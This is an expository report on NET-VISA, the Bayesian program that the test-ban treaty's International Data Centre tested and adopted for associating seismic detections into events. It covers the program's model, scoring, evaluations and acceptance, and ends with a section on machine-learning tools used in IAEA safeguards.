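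In 2008 the CTBTO added machine learning, which was new to the organisation, to the programme of a scientific project that would lead to a conference in Vienna in June 2009. It held a preparatory workshop from 23 to 27 March 2009. *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood* (Le Bras, Arora and colleagues, 2019) lists this workshop as a "boot camp" for seismology. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his doctoral student Nimar Arora then proposed to rebuild the automatic processing in two stages. The first, NET-VISA, would take the same detections as GA and produce the same kind of event list. The second, SIG-VISA, would work directly from the recorded waveforms.

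The researchers needed data that the IDC had not made freely available since 2000. The CTBTO set up the virtual Data Exploitation Centre, a platform that let academics use its data for particular studies. It gave the NET-VISA team three months of detections, from 22 March to 20 June 2009. This access was much narrower than the open access the National Academy of Sciences had wanted, but it allowed people outside the treaty system to test a replacement for one of its main programs.

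Ronan Le Bras, who had helped build GA and co-written the original 1994 report on it, also worked on the evaluation of NET-VISA at the CTBTO. *Machine Learning at the CTBTO* (Le Bras, Russell and colleagues, 2011) describes both NET-VISA and a more modest Berkeley project, False Events Identification, which predicted whether an analyst would keep each event in SEL3. Its predictions were right more than 80 per cent of the time when the training data came from shortly before the test. When the training and test periods were far apart, performance fell by 25 to 30 per cent, regardless of the amount of training data.

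Le Bras and colleagues blamed changes in the station network. A new station alters which detections GA combines, so the patterns the program learned from the old network no longer apply. They concluded that the IDC would have to retrain the program whenever the network changed. Even with retraining, a program that only sorts GA's events into true and false can't recover real events that GA missed.

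### The model: how events produce detections

NET-VISA is not a neural network. Its designers wrote a generative model, a description of how events give rise to detections that is complete enough for a computer to produce an artificial set of both. They chose the form of each part from seismology and statistics, then estimated the numbers from past data. Bayes' rule lets the program reason backwards, from the detections to the events:

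P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

The left side is the probability of a particular list of events, given the detections. The first term on the right, called the prior, is the probability of that list before anyone looks at the detections. The last term is the probability of getting those detections if the list is correct. NET-VISA searches for the list that maximizes the product. Arora calls this an "open universe" model in his Berkeley thesis, *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, because the number of events is not known in advance.

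The prior treats events as occurring at random at an average rate of 4.6 an hour. Each additional unit of magnitude makes them ten times rarer, and all depths down to 700 kilometres are equally likely. The prior for location combines two maps:

P(location) = 0.999 × (density of past events) + 0.001 × (uniform density over the Earth)

The first map assigns most of the probability to places where events have occurred before. The second map matters for a test ban because it assigns some probability to an explosion where no earthquakes have been recorded.

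The next part of the model gives the probability *p* that a particular station detects a particular type of wave from an event. NET-VISA covers 14 types. For each one, it calculates the log-odds of detection from the event's magnitude and depth and its distance from the station:

log [p ÷ (1 − p)] = w₀ + w₁ × magnitude + w₂ × depth + w₃ × distance + …

Training sets the weights *w* separately for each station. If a station has little data, as a new one does, its weights stay close to the average for all stations.

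If a station does detect the wave, the model predicts its arrival time, direction, strength and the other measurements. The predicted time is the time of the event plus the travel time from a standard table. The remaining error follows a Laplace distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability than a bell curve does. If errors are typically about one second, an error of ten seconds lowers the logarithm of the probability by 10 under a Laplace distribution and by 50 under a bell curve. One bad reading is therefore less likely to rule out an otherwise convincing event.

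The model also has to account for detections that don't belong to any event. Each station has its own rate of false detections, which can come from any direction. Coda detections resemble the signal before them in direction and strength, so the program would attribute many of them to nonexistent events if the model didn't treat them separately. IDC analysts did not mark coda detections in their bulletins, so Arora and colleagues labelled the training examples with a rule of their own, one of a few hand-written rules in the new program. They counted an unused detection as coda if it came within 30 seconds of another at the same station and from a similar direction.

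For the rest of the training, they used two and a half months of the LEB, with 8,313 events and more than 1.1 million detections. Estimating the numbers took about an hour.

### Scoring an event

NET-VISA decides whether an event belongs on the list by comparing two hypotheses. In one, the event happened and caused the detections assigned to it. In the other, it didn't happen and those detections were noise or coda. The event's score is the probability of the first hypothesis divided by the probability of the second, so the program keeps events that score more than 1. The logarithm of the score is easier to work with, and its threshold is 0.

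Each detection has a score of its own:

S(detection) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [P(measurements | event) ÷ P(measurements | noise or coda)]

The logarithm of the event's score is the sum of three parts: the logarithm of the prior, log(1 − p) for every station and type of wave, and the logarithms of the detection scores. The first two parts are usually strongly negative, because an event at any exact place and time is improbable and because many stations might have detected it, so the detection scores must be high enough to offset them.

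The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the prior and the (1 − p) terms add up to −22, using natural logarithms.

| Evidence | p | p ÷ (1 − p) | Measurements: event against noise | Change in log-odds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detections yet | | | | | −22.0 |
| Station A | 0.8 | 4 | 1,000 to 1 | +8.3 | −13.7 |
| Station B | 0.5 | 1 | 5,000 to 1 | +8.5 | −5.2 |
| Station C | 0.2 | 0.25 | 20,000 to 1 | +8.5 | +3.3 |

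The third detection raises the total above 0, so the program keeps the event. If a fourth station that would have detected such an event 95 per cent of the time recorded nothing, it adds log(0.05), or −3.0, and the total falls to 0.3, barely above the threshold. A second missing signal of the same kind would remove the event from the list.

A small event of 22 March 2009, in the ocean north-east of New Zealand, shows the same arithmetic with real data. GA and NET-VISA both used two P-waves recorded in Australia. GA combined them with a weak match at a third station and placed the event about 8 degrees from the analysts' location. NET-VISA instead added an S-wave recorded in New Zealand, although the software had not detected the matching P-wave there, and placed the event within 2 degrees of the analysts' location. The three detections in its solution had log-scores of 8.8, 12.6 and 14.8,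 a total of 36.2. The prior and the missing detections reduced this by about 20, giving the event a score of 16.0. GA's version of the event scored −1.8, so NET-VISA would have rejected it.

The analysts' own version scored 13.3, less than NET-VISA's. If the analysts were right about the location, the most accurate answer did not get the highest score. They had found the missing P-wave in the recording by hand, while NET-VISA could use only the detections that the software gave it. A score of 16 also does not mean that the odds of a real event were nine million to one, because the program scores one best explanation rather than adding up all the possible ones, and the accuracy of its odds depends on its assumptions.

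The prior at NET-VISA's location was about 1,500 times higher than at GA's, a difference of 7.3 on the logarithmic scale. A prior that favours places with many earthquakes is useful for detecting earthquakes, but a state hiding a nuclear test might well choose a place with few. In the illustrative example, lowering the location term by 7 would reduce the total from 3.3 to −3.7, and the program would delete a real event.

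Le Bras and colleagues checked for this problem with North Korea's test of May 2009, using a version of NET-VISA trained only on earlier data. The program found the explosion and linked it to 53 stations, compared with 39 for GA. Analysts matched the 53 and added eight more by hand. This shows that the location prior does not prevent the program from finding an explosion outside the usual earthquake zones. But the prior hardly mattered with so many detections, and a smaller explosion that only three or four stations record is a harder case.

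### Searching for the best list

There are too many possible lists for a computer to try them all, so NET-VISA starts by treating every detection as noise or coda and then makes a series of small changes. It works through the data in overlapping 30-minute windows.

The birth move proposes new events. The program takes one detection and assumes that it is a P-wave from an event at the surface. It estimates the event's distance from the angle at which the wave reached the station, and its bearing from the wave's direction. It then tries several points within 5 degrees of that location, whereas GA searches its whole grid. The program assigns the detections that fit each point, saves the best candidate, and repeats the process with the remaining detections.

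New events enter the list with no detections assigned to them. In the improve-arrival move, the program assigns each detection in turn to the event and type of wave that best explain it, or returns it to noise or coda if either is a better explanation. This lets NET-VISA change the label that earlier software gave a wave, which GA cannot do.

The improve-event move then adjusts each event. The program picks 100 random combinations of location, depth, time and magnitude close to the event's current values and keeps the combination with the highest score. A better location can make other detections fit, so the program alternates between the two improvement moves many times. The death move comes after this and deletes events whose score is below 1. If it came earlier, it would remove almost every new event before the program could assign detections to it.

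This search can stop at a good list and miss a better one that requires several changes at once. Arora and colleagues tried simple versions of a more random search, which can temporarily accept a worse list, but found them slower and less accurate.

### The claim of 60 per cent fewer missed events

Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on seven days of data not used in training. They counted an event in the LEB as found if a program placed an event within 5 degrees and 50 seconds of it. GA found 69.7 per cent of the 832 events and NET-VISA found 88.5 per cent, with the same proportion of false events. NET-VISA therefore missed about 96 events, 62 per cent fewer than the 252 or so that GA missed.

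The 2013 paper also includes the IDC's own evaluation, which used the REB as the standard and matched events only if they shared at least two detections. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Events in the reviewed bulletin | Found by GA | Found by NET-VISA | Fewer missed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, one week in March 2009 | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% | 62% |
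| IDC, three months from June 2012 | 7,898 | 75.0% | 86.3% | 45% |
| IDC, 27.5 hours during the Tohoku earthquake sequence, March 2011 | 1,078 | 69.3% | 80.0% | 35% |

The IDC's figures are less impressive but still show a large improvement. They also include 340 events that neither program could have matched, because the software had not picked up two usable detections for each. Leaving these out raises the three-month figure to about 55 per cent. SIG-VISA would address this limit by examining the waveforms directly, and *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that it found many additional small events.

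NET-VISA's advantage over GA was greatest where data were scarce. In the researchers' test, it found 77 per cent of the events whose detecting stations all lay to one side, compared with 49 per cent for GA. Both programs found every event that had stations all around it. Their average location errors were almost the same, at 97 kilometres for NET-VISA and 99 for GA. NET-VISA was slightly worse on earthquakes deeper than 400 kilometres, but there were only 31 of these. The comparison slightly favoured NET-VISA because GA's rules did not allow auxiliary stations to start a new event.

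During the Tohoku sequence, NET-VISA produced far fewer false events than GA. Only 14 of its events had no match in the REB, compared with 461 of GA's. This was surprising because NET-VISA's model assumes that events happen independently, which is wrong for aftershocks. Arora and colleagues suggest that most of the aftershocks were large enough for many stations to detect. In the ordinary three-month period, however, about half of each program's events had no match. NET-VISA's list was longer and contained slightly more of them, 6,761 against 6,537, so analysts would still have had many events to reject.

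Some of those unmatched events may have been real. In the continental United States, a national bulletin based on many more stations listed 132 events during the test week. The LEB contained 3 per cent of them and NET-VISA found 14 per cent. About 90 per cent of the events that NET-VISA reported there were in the national bulletin. Le Bras and colleagues had tested an earlier version and found only seven of its 35 American events in the national bulletin, although the list they used was shorter, with 33 events. The later result is encouraging, but it covers one week and about 20 confirmed events.

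### Learning from the analysts it assists

NET-VISA learns what a real event looks like from the analysts' bulletin. If analysts overlook an event, its detections enter the training data as noise or coda. If they regularly overlook a certain kind of event, the program may learn to give that kind a low score. The analysts had also begun their work from GA's list, so NET-VISA could learn to miss some of the same kinds of events as GA, the program it was meant to replace. The extra American events show that NET-VISA can go beyond its training examples, but it may still miss kinds of events that the analysts regularly overlooked.

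The main test used the same bulletin as its standard. Le Bras and colleagues thought this probably favoured GA, since an analyst who starts from a GA event may keep it with only minor changes. The true reduction in missed events could therefore be larger than 62 per cent. If analysts started from NET-VISA's list instead, the bias would favour NET-VISA, and their bulletins would become its new training data. An analyst who accepted a false event too readily would make similar mistakes more likely.

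Seismologists can at least examine what the program has learned, for example by comparing its typical timing error for P-waves at a given station with their own experience. *Model Visualization for NET-VISA (2013)* describes a web-based tool under development to make such checks easier. But these checks would not show how the choice of automatic list affects an analyst's judgement. To find out, Le Bras and colleagues suggested running GA and NET-VISA side by side, with two equally experienced analysts. They thought a long trial would cost too much, but that a trial of a few days, perhaps a week, would be feasible.

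## 2013 to 2026: how the International Data Centre tested and adopted NET-VISA

By 2013, tests had shown that NET-VISA missed far fewer seismic events than Global Association (GA), the rule-based program it was designed to replace. But the International Data Centre (IDC) did not give NET-VISA to all its analysts until 2018, and then only as a supplement to consult after working through GA's list. In 2025 a working group of the states that had signed the test-ban treaty agreed that analysts should start from NET-VISA's list instead.

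### Testing on recorded data

The analysts' first review of NET-VISA covered only 27 hours of data. They examined its events alongside those in SEL3, the last of GA's three automatic lists. By 2012 the developers had reported that NET-VISA missed fewer events than SEL3 and linked more stations to the events it found. The extra links save labour because analysts have fewer detections to look for by hand.

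NET-VISA could not yet take over GA's job because it handled only seismic detections, and the IDC combines these with underwater sound and infrasound. Le Bras and colleagues date the underwater extension to 2014–2015 and the infrasound extension to 2015–2017. Land can block sound travelling through the ocean, so the developers added to the model the probability of a blocked path for each hydrophone station. Because past recordings of underwater signals were scarce, they used recordings from a longer period than they did for earthquakes. For infrasound, they added a separate model of clutter from long-lasting local sources, so that the program would not turn these signals into events.

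The IDC then ran NET-VISA on all the data from 2013. The test copied real operations, including the requests that the IDC sends to auxiliary stations. GA's list for the year contained 54,327 events and NET-VISA's contained 62,487. Analysts had saved 42,782 events in the Late Event Bulletin (LEB), which includes events that too few stations recorded to qualify for the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB). Even if NET-VISA had found every LEB event, almost 20,000 of the events on its list would have had no match.

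The IDC compares such lists by overlap, the share of REB events that the automatic list also contains, and inconsistency, the share of the automatic list's events that are not in the REB. NET-VISA did better than GA on both. In early 2017, CTBTO staff estimated from preliminary tests that it raised overlap by about 10 percentage points, which meant about 40 per cent fewer missed events. The estimated reduction in missed events had fallen as the tests became more realistic, but it was still large. It had been 62 per cent in the researchers' own test on one week of data and 45 per cent in the IDC's evaluation of three months in 2012.

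### A button for the analysts

GA's output affects the work of several teams at the IDC and the products that governments receive, so the IDC added NET-VISA to the existing routine before replacing anything. At the time, analysts reviewed SEL3 and then used Scanner, a tool that looks for more small events using stations unusually sensitive to particular regions. The developers gave analysts a "NET-VISA button", which showed them the events on NET-VISA's list that they had not already seen.

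Two analysts tried the button in two short trials on a test system.

| Trial | Days of data | NET-VISA events shown | Accepted into the LEB | Of these, good enough for the REB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the finished bulletin | 3 | 116 | 42 (36%) | 6 |
| Added before the use of Scanner | 5 | 177 | 75 (42%) | 33 |

In the first trial, the analysts reviewed three days of data that the IDC had already finished analysing. Using NET-VISA, they found 14 events a day that GA, Scanner and the original analysts had all missed, although only two a day met the stricter rules for the REB. For the second trial, the developers removed the events that had come from Scanner, to imitate the point in a normal day when an analyst would press the button. The analysts accepted 15 events a day, nearly seven of which qualified for the REB. But Scanner had originally found some of these events, so the second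 trial overstates what NET-VISA would add to the final bulletin.

The analysts rejected more than half of the events they saw in each trial. In both trials, an event counted as real if an analyst accepted it, so automation bias would have made the program look better than it was.

In July 2017 the IDC began producing NET-VISA's list, VSEL3, every day alongside SEL3. At first the list used only the primary seismic stations, and two analysts examined the results as an experiment. According to Le Bras and colleagues, these results did not go into the REB. All analysts used the list for data from 1 January 2018 onwards, and in June 2018 the IDC added the auxiliary seismic, underwater and infrasound detections.

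Each week the program relearned most of its seismic probabilities from the latest 60 days of the LEB. The developers had compared several training periods and chosen the one with the lowest error score, in which a false event counted one tenth as much as a missed one.

This arrangement carried little risk, since if NET-VISA failed, analysts would still have had the same GA list as before. But it wasted part of NET-VISA's advantage, because analysts still had to correct GA's version of each event first, even when NET-VISA had a more complete one. GA's early lists, SEL1 and SEL2, also still determined which recordings the IDC requested from auxiliary stations. If GA missed an event in both lists, NET-VISA might not receive the auxiliary data that would have helped it find the event.

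### Missed events and false events in daily use

From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's overlap with the REB averaged 86.36 per cent, compared with 69.75 per cent for GA. Its inconsistency averaged 52.54 per cent, compared with 55.90 per cent for GA. Overlap and inconsistency are percentages of different lists, so they are easier to compare when converted into numbers of events for every 100 in the REB.

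If each automatic event matches at most one reviewed event, GA has 69.75 matched events for the 100 reviewed events. These make up 44.1 per cent of its list, since 55.9 per cent has no match, so the whole list contains 69.75 ÷ 0.441, or about 158 events, of which about 88 are not in the REB. The same calculation for NET-VISA gives 86.36 ÷ 0.4746, or about 182 events, of which about 96 are not in the REB.

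| For every 100 events in the REB | GA | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Events found | 70 | 86 |
| Events missed | 30 | 14 |
| Events on the automatic list | 158 | 182 |
| Events with no match ("false") | 88 | 96 |
| Cost, if a false event costs a tenth of a miss | 39 | 23 |

If a false event counts one-tenth as much as a missed one, GA's error score is 30 + 88 ÷ 10, or about 39, and NET-VISA's is 14 + 96 ÷ 10, or about 23. NET-VISA's score is therefore about 40 per cent lower, although it gives analysts about seven more false events to reject. Its inconsistency is lower only because it also finds more real events, which lengthens the list. An analyst who judged NET-VISA by its number of false events could reasonably think it worse than GA.

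The choice of one tenth hardly affects the result. GA would do better only if a false event were more than 2.3 times as bad as a missed one, which is hard to imagine at an organisation that looks for secret explosions. The assumption about matching also seems sound, because it implies that NET-VISA's list was 1.15 times as long as GA's, and the actual ratio over roughly the same period was 1.16.

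The overlap figures probably overstate NET-VISA's advantage over GA. By 2018 the REB included events that analysts had found by pressing the NET-VISA button, which only brought up events missing from what they had already reviewed. Each one that reached the REB raised NET-VISA's overlap and lowered GA's. The tests reported in early 2017 used bulletins that analysts had made without NET-VISA, and the difference in overlap was about 10 percentage points, compared with nearly 17 in daily use. Some of the extra seven points may be due to analysts adding events they found with the button.

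The word "false" is also too harsh for many of the unmatched events. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments*, found that the share of LEB events that did not reach the REB grew from 4 per cent in 2002 to 26 per cent in 2022, as the number of stations grew. At the 2022 rate, for every 100 events in the REB, analysts save about 35 more that they judge to be real but that do not meet the REB's rules. If an automatic program finds one of these events, the event does not count towards the program's overlap and increases its inconsistency.

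In the eastern Mediterranean, for example, NET-VISA listed 3,188 events in a rectangle around Greece and western Turkey while GA listed 1,478, a ratio of 2.16 compared with 1.16 worldwide. The developers thought an auxiliary station on Crete explained this better than the possibility they had considered first, that GA had placed some of the events too deep, in the zone where one plate sinks under the Aegean. NET-VISA can use an auxiliary station to start an event, which GA cannot do, and it linked the Crete station's detections to events in the area 5,050 times, compared with 331 for GA. Analysts confirmed at least some of the extra events, but many could not enter the REB because too few primary stations had recorded them.

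The effect on the finished bulletin was smaller than the overlap figures might suggest. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023), IDC analysts compared three periods and found about 4.6 per cent more events in the LEB after NET-VISA was introduced, or seven more a day on average. Events that came from scanning rose by 17.9 per cent. Comparing different periods can't fully separate NET-VISA's effect from changes in the stations or in the number of earthquakes. Still, a modest increase is plausible, because analysts had always found many of the events GA missed by hand. NET-VISA could save them much of that work, but only if they opened its list first.

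### 292 events confirmed by other networks

All these comparisons depend on the analysts' own judgement of which events are real. To avoid this, the developers used a list of 292 events from 2013 published by the International Seismological Centre, which collects data from seismological agencies around the world. Each event's location is accurate to within 5 kilometres, and no event's inclusion on the list depended on the IDC's bulletins.

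Le Bras and colleagues counted an event as found if a bulletin listed an event within two minutes of it and within 5 degrees in both latitude and longitude.

| Bulletin | Events found, out of 292 | Average location error | Average error for the 93 events in all three bulletins |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET-VISA | 135 | 98 km | 90 km |
| Analysts (LEB) | 126 | 21 km | 19 km |
| GA (SEL3) | 99 | 81 km | 75 km |

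NET-VISA found more of the events than the analysts did. It found 22 that they had missed, and they found 13 that it had missed. This is the best evidence that the program finds real events, not just what analysts expect to see. The matching rule is generous, since 5 degrees of latitude is about 550 kilometres. But NET-VISA's list contained only about seven events an hour for the whole world, so chance matches within that distance and two minutes should have been very rare.

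All three bulletins missed 144 of the events, almost half. Many were probably small events that a dense local network could record but the treaty network could not, and even a better association program can't find an event without detections.

The analysts' location errors were much smaller than those of either program. On the same 93 events (last column), NET-VISA's error was 15 kilometres larger than GA's and 71 kilometres larger than the analysts'. The additional events NET-VISA found, which may have been hard to locate, are therefore not the main reason for its larger average error. In the 2009 test, NET-VISA and GA had almost equal location errors.

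This is a serious weakness for a treaty inspection. Inspectors may search at most 1,000 square kilometres, and a circle of that size has a radius of about 18 kilometres. If a state based its request on an automatic location that was 90 kilometres off, the inspectors would search the wrong place. An analyst can greatly reduce that error by correcting the arrival times and adding missing stations. The figures therefore support using NET-VISA to draw attention to an event and having analysts work out where it happened.

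### "Not physical" and "a black box"

In 2018, Elena Tomuta, then head of the IDC's software applications section, described how people had reacted to the program. She began by defining trust as "firm belief in the reliability, truth or ability" of someone or something. The objections she recorded in *Trustworthy AI Systems* included "The model is not physical" and "It's a black-box". She also asked what "better" meant for the IDC, and what it should treat as the truth when it compared programs. Neither question has an obvious answer, because NET-VISA is better than GA at finding events but worse at locating them, and the analysts' bulletin misses some real events.

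The first objection is mostly mistaken. NET-VISA uses the same standard table of travel times as GA and the same correction for the way waves weaken with distance. It adds statistics about how far real measurements differ from these predictions. If P-waves at a station usually arrive half a second late, the program learns to correct for the delay. This correction is useful even though the program does not model the cause, which may be rock under the station that slows the waves.

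A critic could still object to probabilities that summarise past data without a physical explanation. The developers partly conceded this. After the program had been in daily use for two years, their plans for future work still included better understanding the physical basis for what it had learned. They also wanted to find out whether weekly training was necessary or whether probabilities that varied with the season would work as well.

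The black-box complaint is also weaker for NET-VISA than it would be for a neural network. Tomuta replied that people could examine the code and that the IDC could explain both the model and individual events. NET-VISA saves a score for every event and for every detection linked to it. If an expert doubts an event, an analyst can look up which stations contributed most to the score and check their recordings. GA, with its many hand-tuned settings, was not very transparent either.

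But open code only helps people who have the time and training to read it, and an explanation from the developers may not satisfy someone who doubts them. Tomuta's other remedy was to involve the doubters in testing and use. *Machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood* (Le Bras, 2019) reports that experts from the signatory states took part in the offline tests. Between 2011 and 2019, the waveform experts who met at sessions of Working Group B, the CTBTO's technical body of member states, criticised the program and suggested changes, some of which the developers adopted. Tomuta added that people's "culture" influenced how they saw the software. A seismologist who has spent years working with travel-time curves may well find a rule about arrival times easier to accept than a ratio of probabilities, even when both lead to the same event.

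### Explosions in places without earthquakes

Tomuta also listed bias as a risk, because natural events dominate the training data. The developers had faced a specific version of this objection during the evaluation, because the location prior, which comes mainly from a ten-year earthquake catalogue, lowers the score of a real explosion at a site where earthquakes almost never happen.

The developers answered with North Korea's test of February 2013, which fell in the year they had rerun. The explosion had an event score of 821.5 on the program's logarithmic scale, including −12.7 for its location. Across all NET-VISA's events in 2013, the location score ranged from −4.4 in the most favoured place to −23.8 in the least favoured, so even a very improbable location would have made almost no difference to the explosion's score.

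This is a convincing answer for an explosion of that size but, as with the 2009 test, a marginal event can lose far fewer points before it is deleted. If the same signals came from a location with a score of −23.8, an event would score 11.1 points lower, enough to delete one that had scored 10 at a location like North Korea's.

North Korea had already carried out two nuclear tests before 2013. If the earthquake catalogue included them, the location score was higher than it would have been at a new site.

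The smallest North Korean test, in 2006, is a better guide to where the problem starts. GA linked 13 detections to it. In the 2009 New Zealand example, three detections each contributed 9 to 15 points. Thirteen detections of similar quality would probably outweigh any penalty for an unusual location, even after deductions for stations that recorded nothing. The objection therefore matters mainly for explosions well below half a kiloton, or for larger ones that a state has muffled. These are near or below the network's detection limit, but they are also the ones a state would most likely try to hide.

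Training on earthquakes could also cause a different problem. NET-VISA may treat a missing S-wave as evidence against an event, although this is normal for an explosion. The 2013 test shows that strong P-waves can easily outweigh the missing S-wave, but again, the result might be different with only three or four detections.

The developers planned to test harder cases with artificial data. In 2019, Le Bras and colleagues gave two examples: an explosion close to a large aftershock sequence, where the program has to separate the explosion's signals from many others, and an explosion in the part of the world where the treaty network is least sensitive. Such tests address the objection much more directly than another large declared explosion would, although someone has to decide what the artificial signals look like.

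### From supplement to starting point

In 2019 the developers gave "Full replacement of GA" as their next step, and Le Bras wrote that this would happen "if sufficient confidence is established". Approval took another six years.

The IDC first had to test NET-VISA in all three stages of automatic processing. The lists from these stages are the IDC's first products that would point to a suspicious explosion, so it was not enough for NET-VISA to work well only as an addition to SEL3. A full test took place in 2021. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos of Geoscience Australia, the Australian government's geological agency, reviewed it along with the results from daily operations. NET-VISA again did better than GA, but partly because it had created some events that did not meet the IDC's event definition criteria, which set the minimum evidence for an event. When the reviewers applied the criteria to its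 output, its performance fell by 5 per cent.

Nikolova and Spiliopoulos thought that ten more years of experience had given the IDC enough data to revise the old criteria, rather than simply make NET-VISA follow them. The criteria date from GSETT-3, an international monitoring trial of the 1990s, and were meant to limit the work of analysts and computers. Looser criteria would let more small events into the REB, but analysts would have to spend more time on events with little evidence.

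At the same conference in June 2023, CTBTO staff and the program's developers reported on a newer version in *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023). They described tests of the full sequence of stages, with event screening criteria built in and a human analyst reviewing the results. By then NET-VISA had been in daily use for more than five years, but it had not yet taken over GA's role.

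Experts also worried about reliability, because an error during the weekly training could interrupt the IDC's work. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes the solution, which was to learn the probabilities from five to ten years of data and keep them fixed for a year or longer. This required new software, because the old version held its training data in the computer's memory and could use only about three months' worth.

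Shashkin and colleagues took probabilities from ten years of data and tested them on events from 13 May to 8 July, using the LEB as the standard. Overlap rose from 77.0 to 78.0 per cent. A combined measure of errors, in which a missed event counts about ten times as much as a false one, fell from 0.233 to 0.228. These overlap figures cannot be compared with the 86 per cent from 2018 and 2019, because the LEB contains many small events that the REB leaves out.

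The improvement is too small to show that ten years of data are clearly better than two or three months. But the change was meant to make the system more dependable, and the test suggests that it did not reduce accuracy. Fixed probabilities should also make the program easier to check, since an outside expert can run the same model for months.

The long-term approach relies on ten-year averages, which may poorly describe a station that has just received new equipment. An eight-week test would not reveal this problem. Changes in the station network had already undermined the predictions of the Berkeley project on false events. NET-VISA should be less affected than the earlier program because it models each station separately, but the IDC will still have to watch how the fixed probabilities perform as the network changes. In 2025 alone, it completed or continued 62 projects to replace or renovate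 station equipment.

The rest of the IDC's software was also changing slowly. Arnal, Zachar and colleagues, in *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data*, describe processing code that had become brittle and expensive to maintain over more than 20 years. Analysts review events in a program that runs on technology modern operating systems no longer support properly, and its developers expect to work on the replacement until 2028. Even a new display for threshold monitoring, which shows how small an event the network could detect at a given time, took about three years to go from prototype to internal operation. The Norwegian institute NORSAR shared the prototype in December 2021, and the IDC put the display into internal operation in January 2025. It replaces a tool from the 1990s and does not involve machine learning. Any new program at the IDC would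 probably have faced some of the delay that NET-VISA did.

Working Group B made the decision at its 65th session, in 2025. NORSAR describes the group as bringing together the 187 states that had signed the treaty. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the group's waveform experts reviewed six presentations on the plan to replace GA with NET-VISA. The group then accepted the experts' proposal that analysts start from the list produced by the latest version of NET-VISA, with the long-term probabilities. Authorised users in the signatory states will also be able to obtain the list.

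The annual report announces that the swap was approved, but not that it was completed, so GA's replacement is agreed but unconfirmed. The proposal concerns the list analysts start from and does not settle whether GA will keep producing SEL1 and SEL2 for some time. Analysts will still review NET-VISA's events before any enter the REB, as they did with GA's.

The swap will also strengthen the feedback between the program and the bulletin it learns from. The long-term probabilities should slow this feedback, because each year would make up only about a tenth of a ten-year training set. But a gradual drift would be hard to see in the overlap figures, which might even improve as the analysts and the program began to miss the same events. The International Seismological Centre's confirmed events would be a better check, since neither NET-VISA nor the IDC's analysts decide which events are included.

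## 2015 to 2026: artificial intelligence in IAEA safeguards

The CTBTO spent years evaluating one program with a single task, and had a long record of reviewed events to test it on. IAEA safeguards staff, by contrast, work with camera footage, satellite images, radiation measurements and documents, and each kind of evidence needs its own software. AI already helps them sort some of this material, but there are few published error rates to judge it by.

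### More evidence than people can review

In 2024, IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency drew conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, expects the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

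Cameras supply much of the evidence. In 2021 the IAEA maintained more than 1,300 of them, which ran around the clock for a total of about 31,000 hours a day. Inspectors use the footage to check whether anyone moved nuclear material or misused a plant while they were away. They don't watch all of it, but at some facilities reviewing one month of video still takes several person-days, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*. A growing number of facilities also need their footage reviewed almost in real time. Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira think this can be difficult with current working methods (*Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review*, 2022).

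Other analysts check whether a state has declared all its nuclear activities by comparing its declarations with satellite images, scientific papers, news reports, databases and social media, in many languages. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, writes that the satellite work is so manual that analysts can generally cover only some of the facilities. This is a strong argument for automation, because the alternative to imperfect software may be that nobody looks at images of the remaining facilities.

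### What the tools do

| Task | Input | Output | Who checks it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance review | Camera images | Images that may show a relevant object or activity | Inspector | Some use; newer models on trial |
| Satellite image analysis | Images of a site from different dates | Places that may have changed | Image analyst | Some use; much of the work still manual |
| Document triage | Papers, news, scans and recordings | A ranked, translated or transcribed selection | Information analyst | Some use; generative AI under study |
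| Fuel and radiation measurement | Radiation spectra, or images of spent fuel | An estimate of the material, or a warning that some is missing | Inspector or measurement expert | Research in 2022 |

The agency's older surveillance software looks for changes in the scene. It produces many false alarms because a person walking past or a change in the lighting can also alter the image. Newer tools are designed to recognise what has changed.

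Researchers worked with two American laboratories, Brookhaven and Sandia, on YOLOv3, a neural network that draws a labelled box around each object it recognises. They first tried it on spent fuel casks, the heavy containers in which plants move used reactor fuel. An inspector can compare the cask movements the network finds with those the operator declared. But the network recognises only the kinds of object in its training images, so it would be little help if someone moved fuel in an unfamiliar container.

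Shoman (2024), in *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL*, describes another Sandia program, which developers trained only on normal footage and which flags segments that look different. It therefore needs no examples of theft or diversion, which hardly exist. The drawback is that it may flag rare but legitimate maintenance and miss a diversion that looks like an ordinary cask movement. Sandia has given the algorithm to the IAEA, although that does not show that inspectors use it routinely.

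The European Commission's Joint Research Centre trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) combine a large vision model, already trained on other images, with a small classifier that answers one yes-or-no question about that camera's images. The user labels some images. The tool then selects the images whose labels would improve the classifier most (active learning) and copies the user's labels to similar images. Six of the paper's authors work at the IAEA, and the team tested the tool at the nuclear inspectorates.

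The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that its surveillance tool reduces the number of events that need manual review by 98 per cent and still finds everything that matters. Euratom, which inspects civil nuclear material in the European Union, is deploying the tool. The figure is the developer's own and does not describe the IAEA's results.

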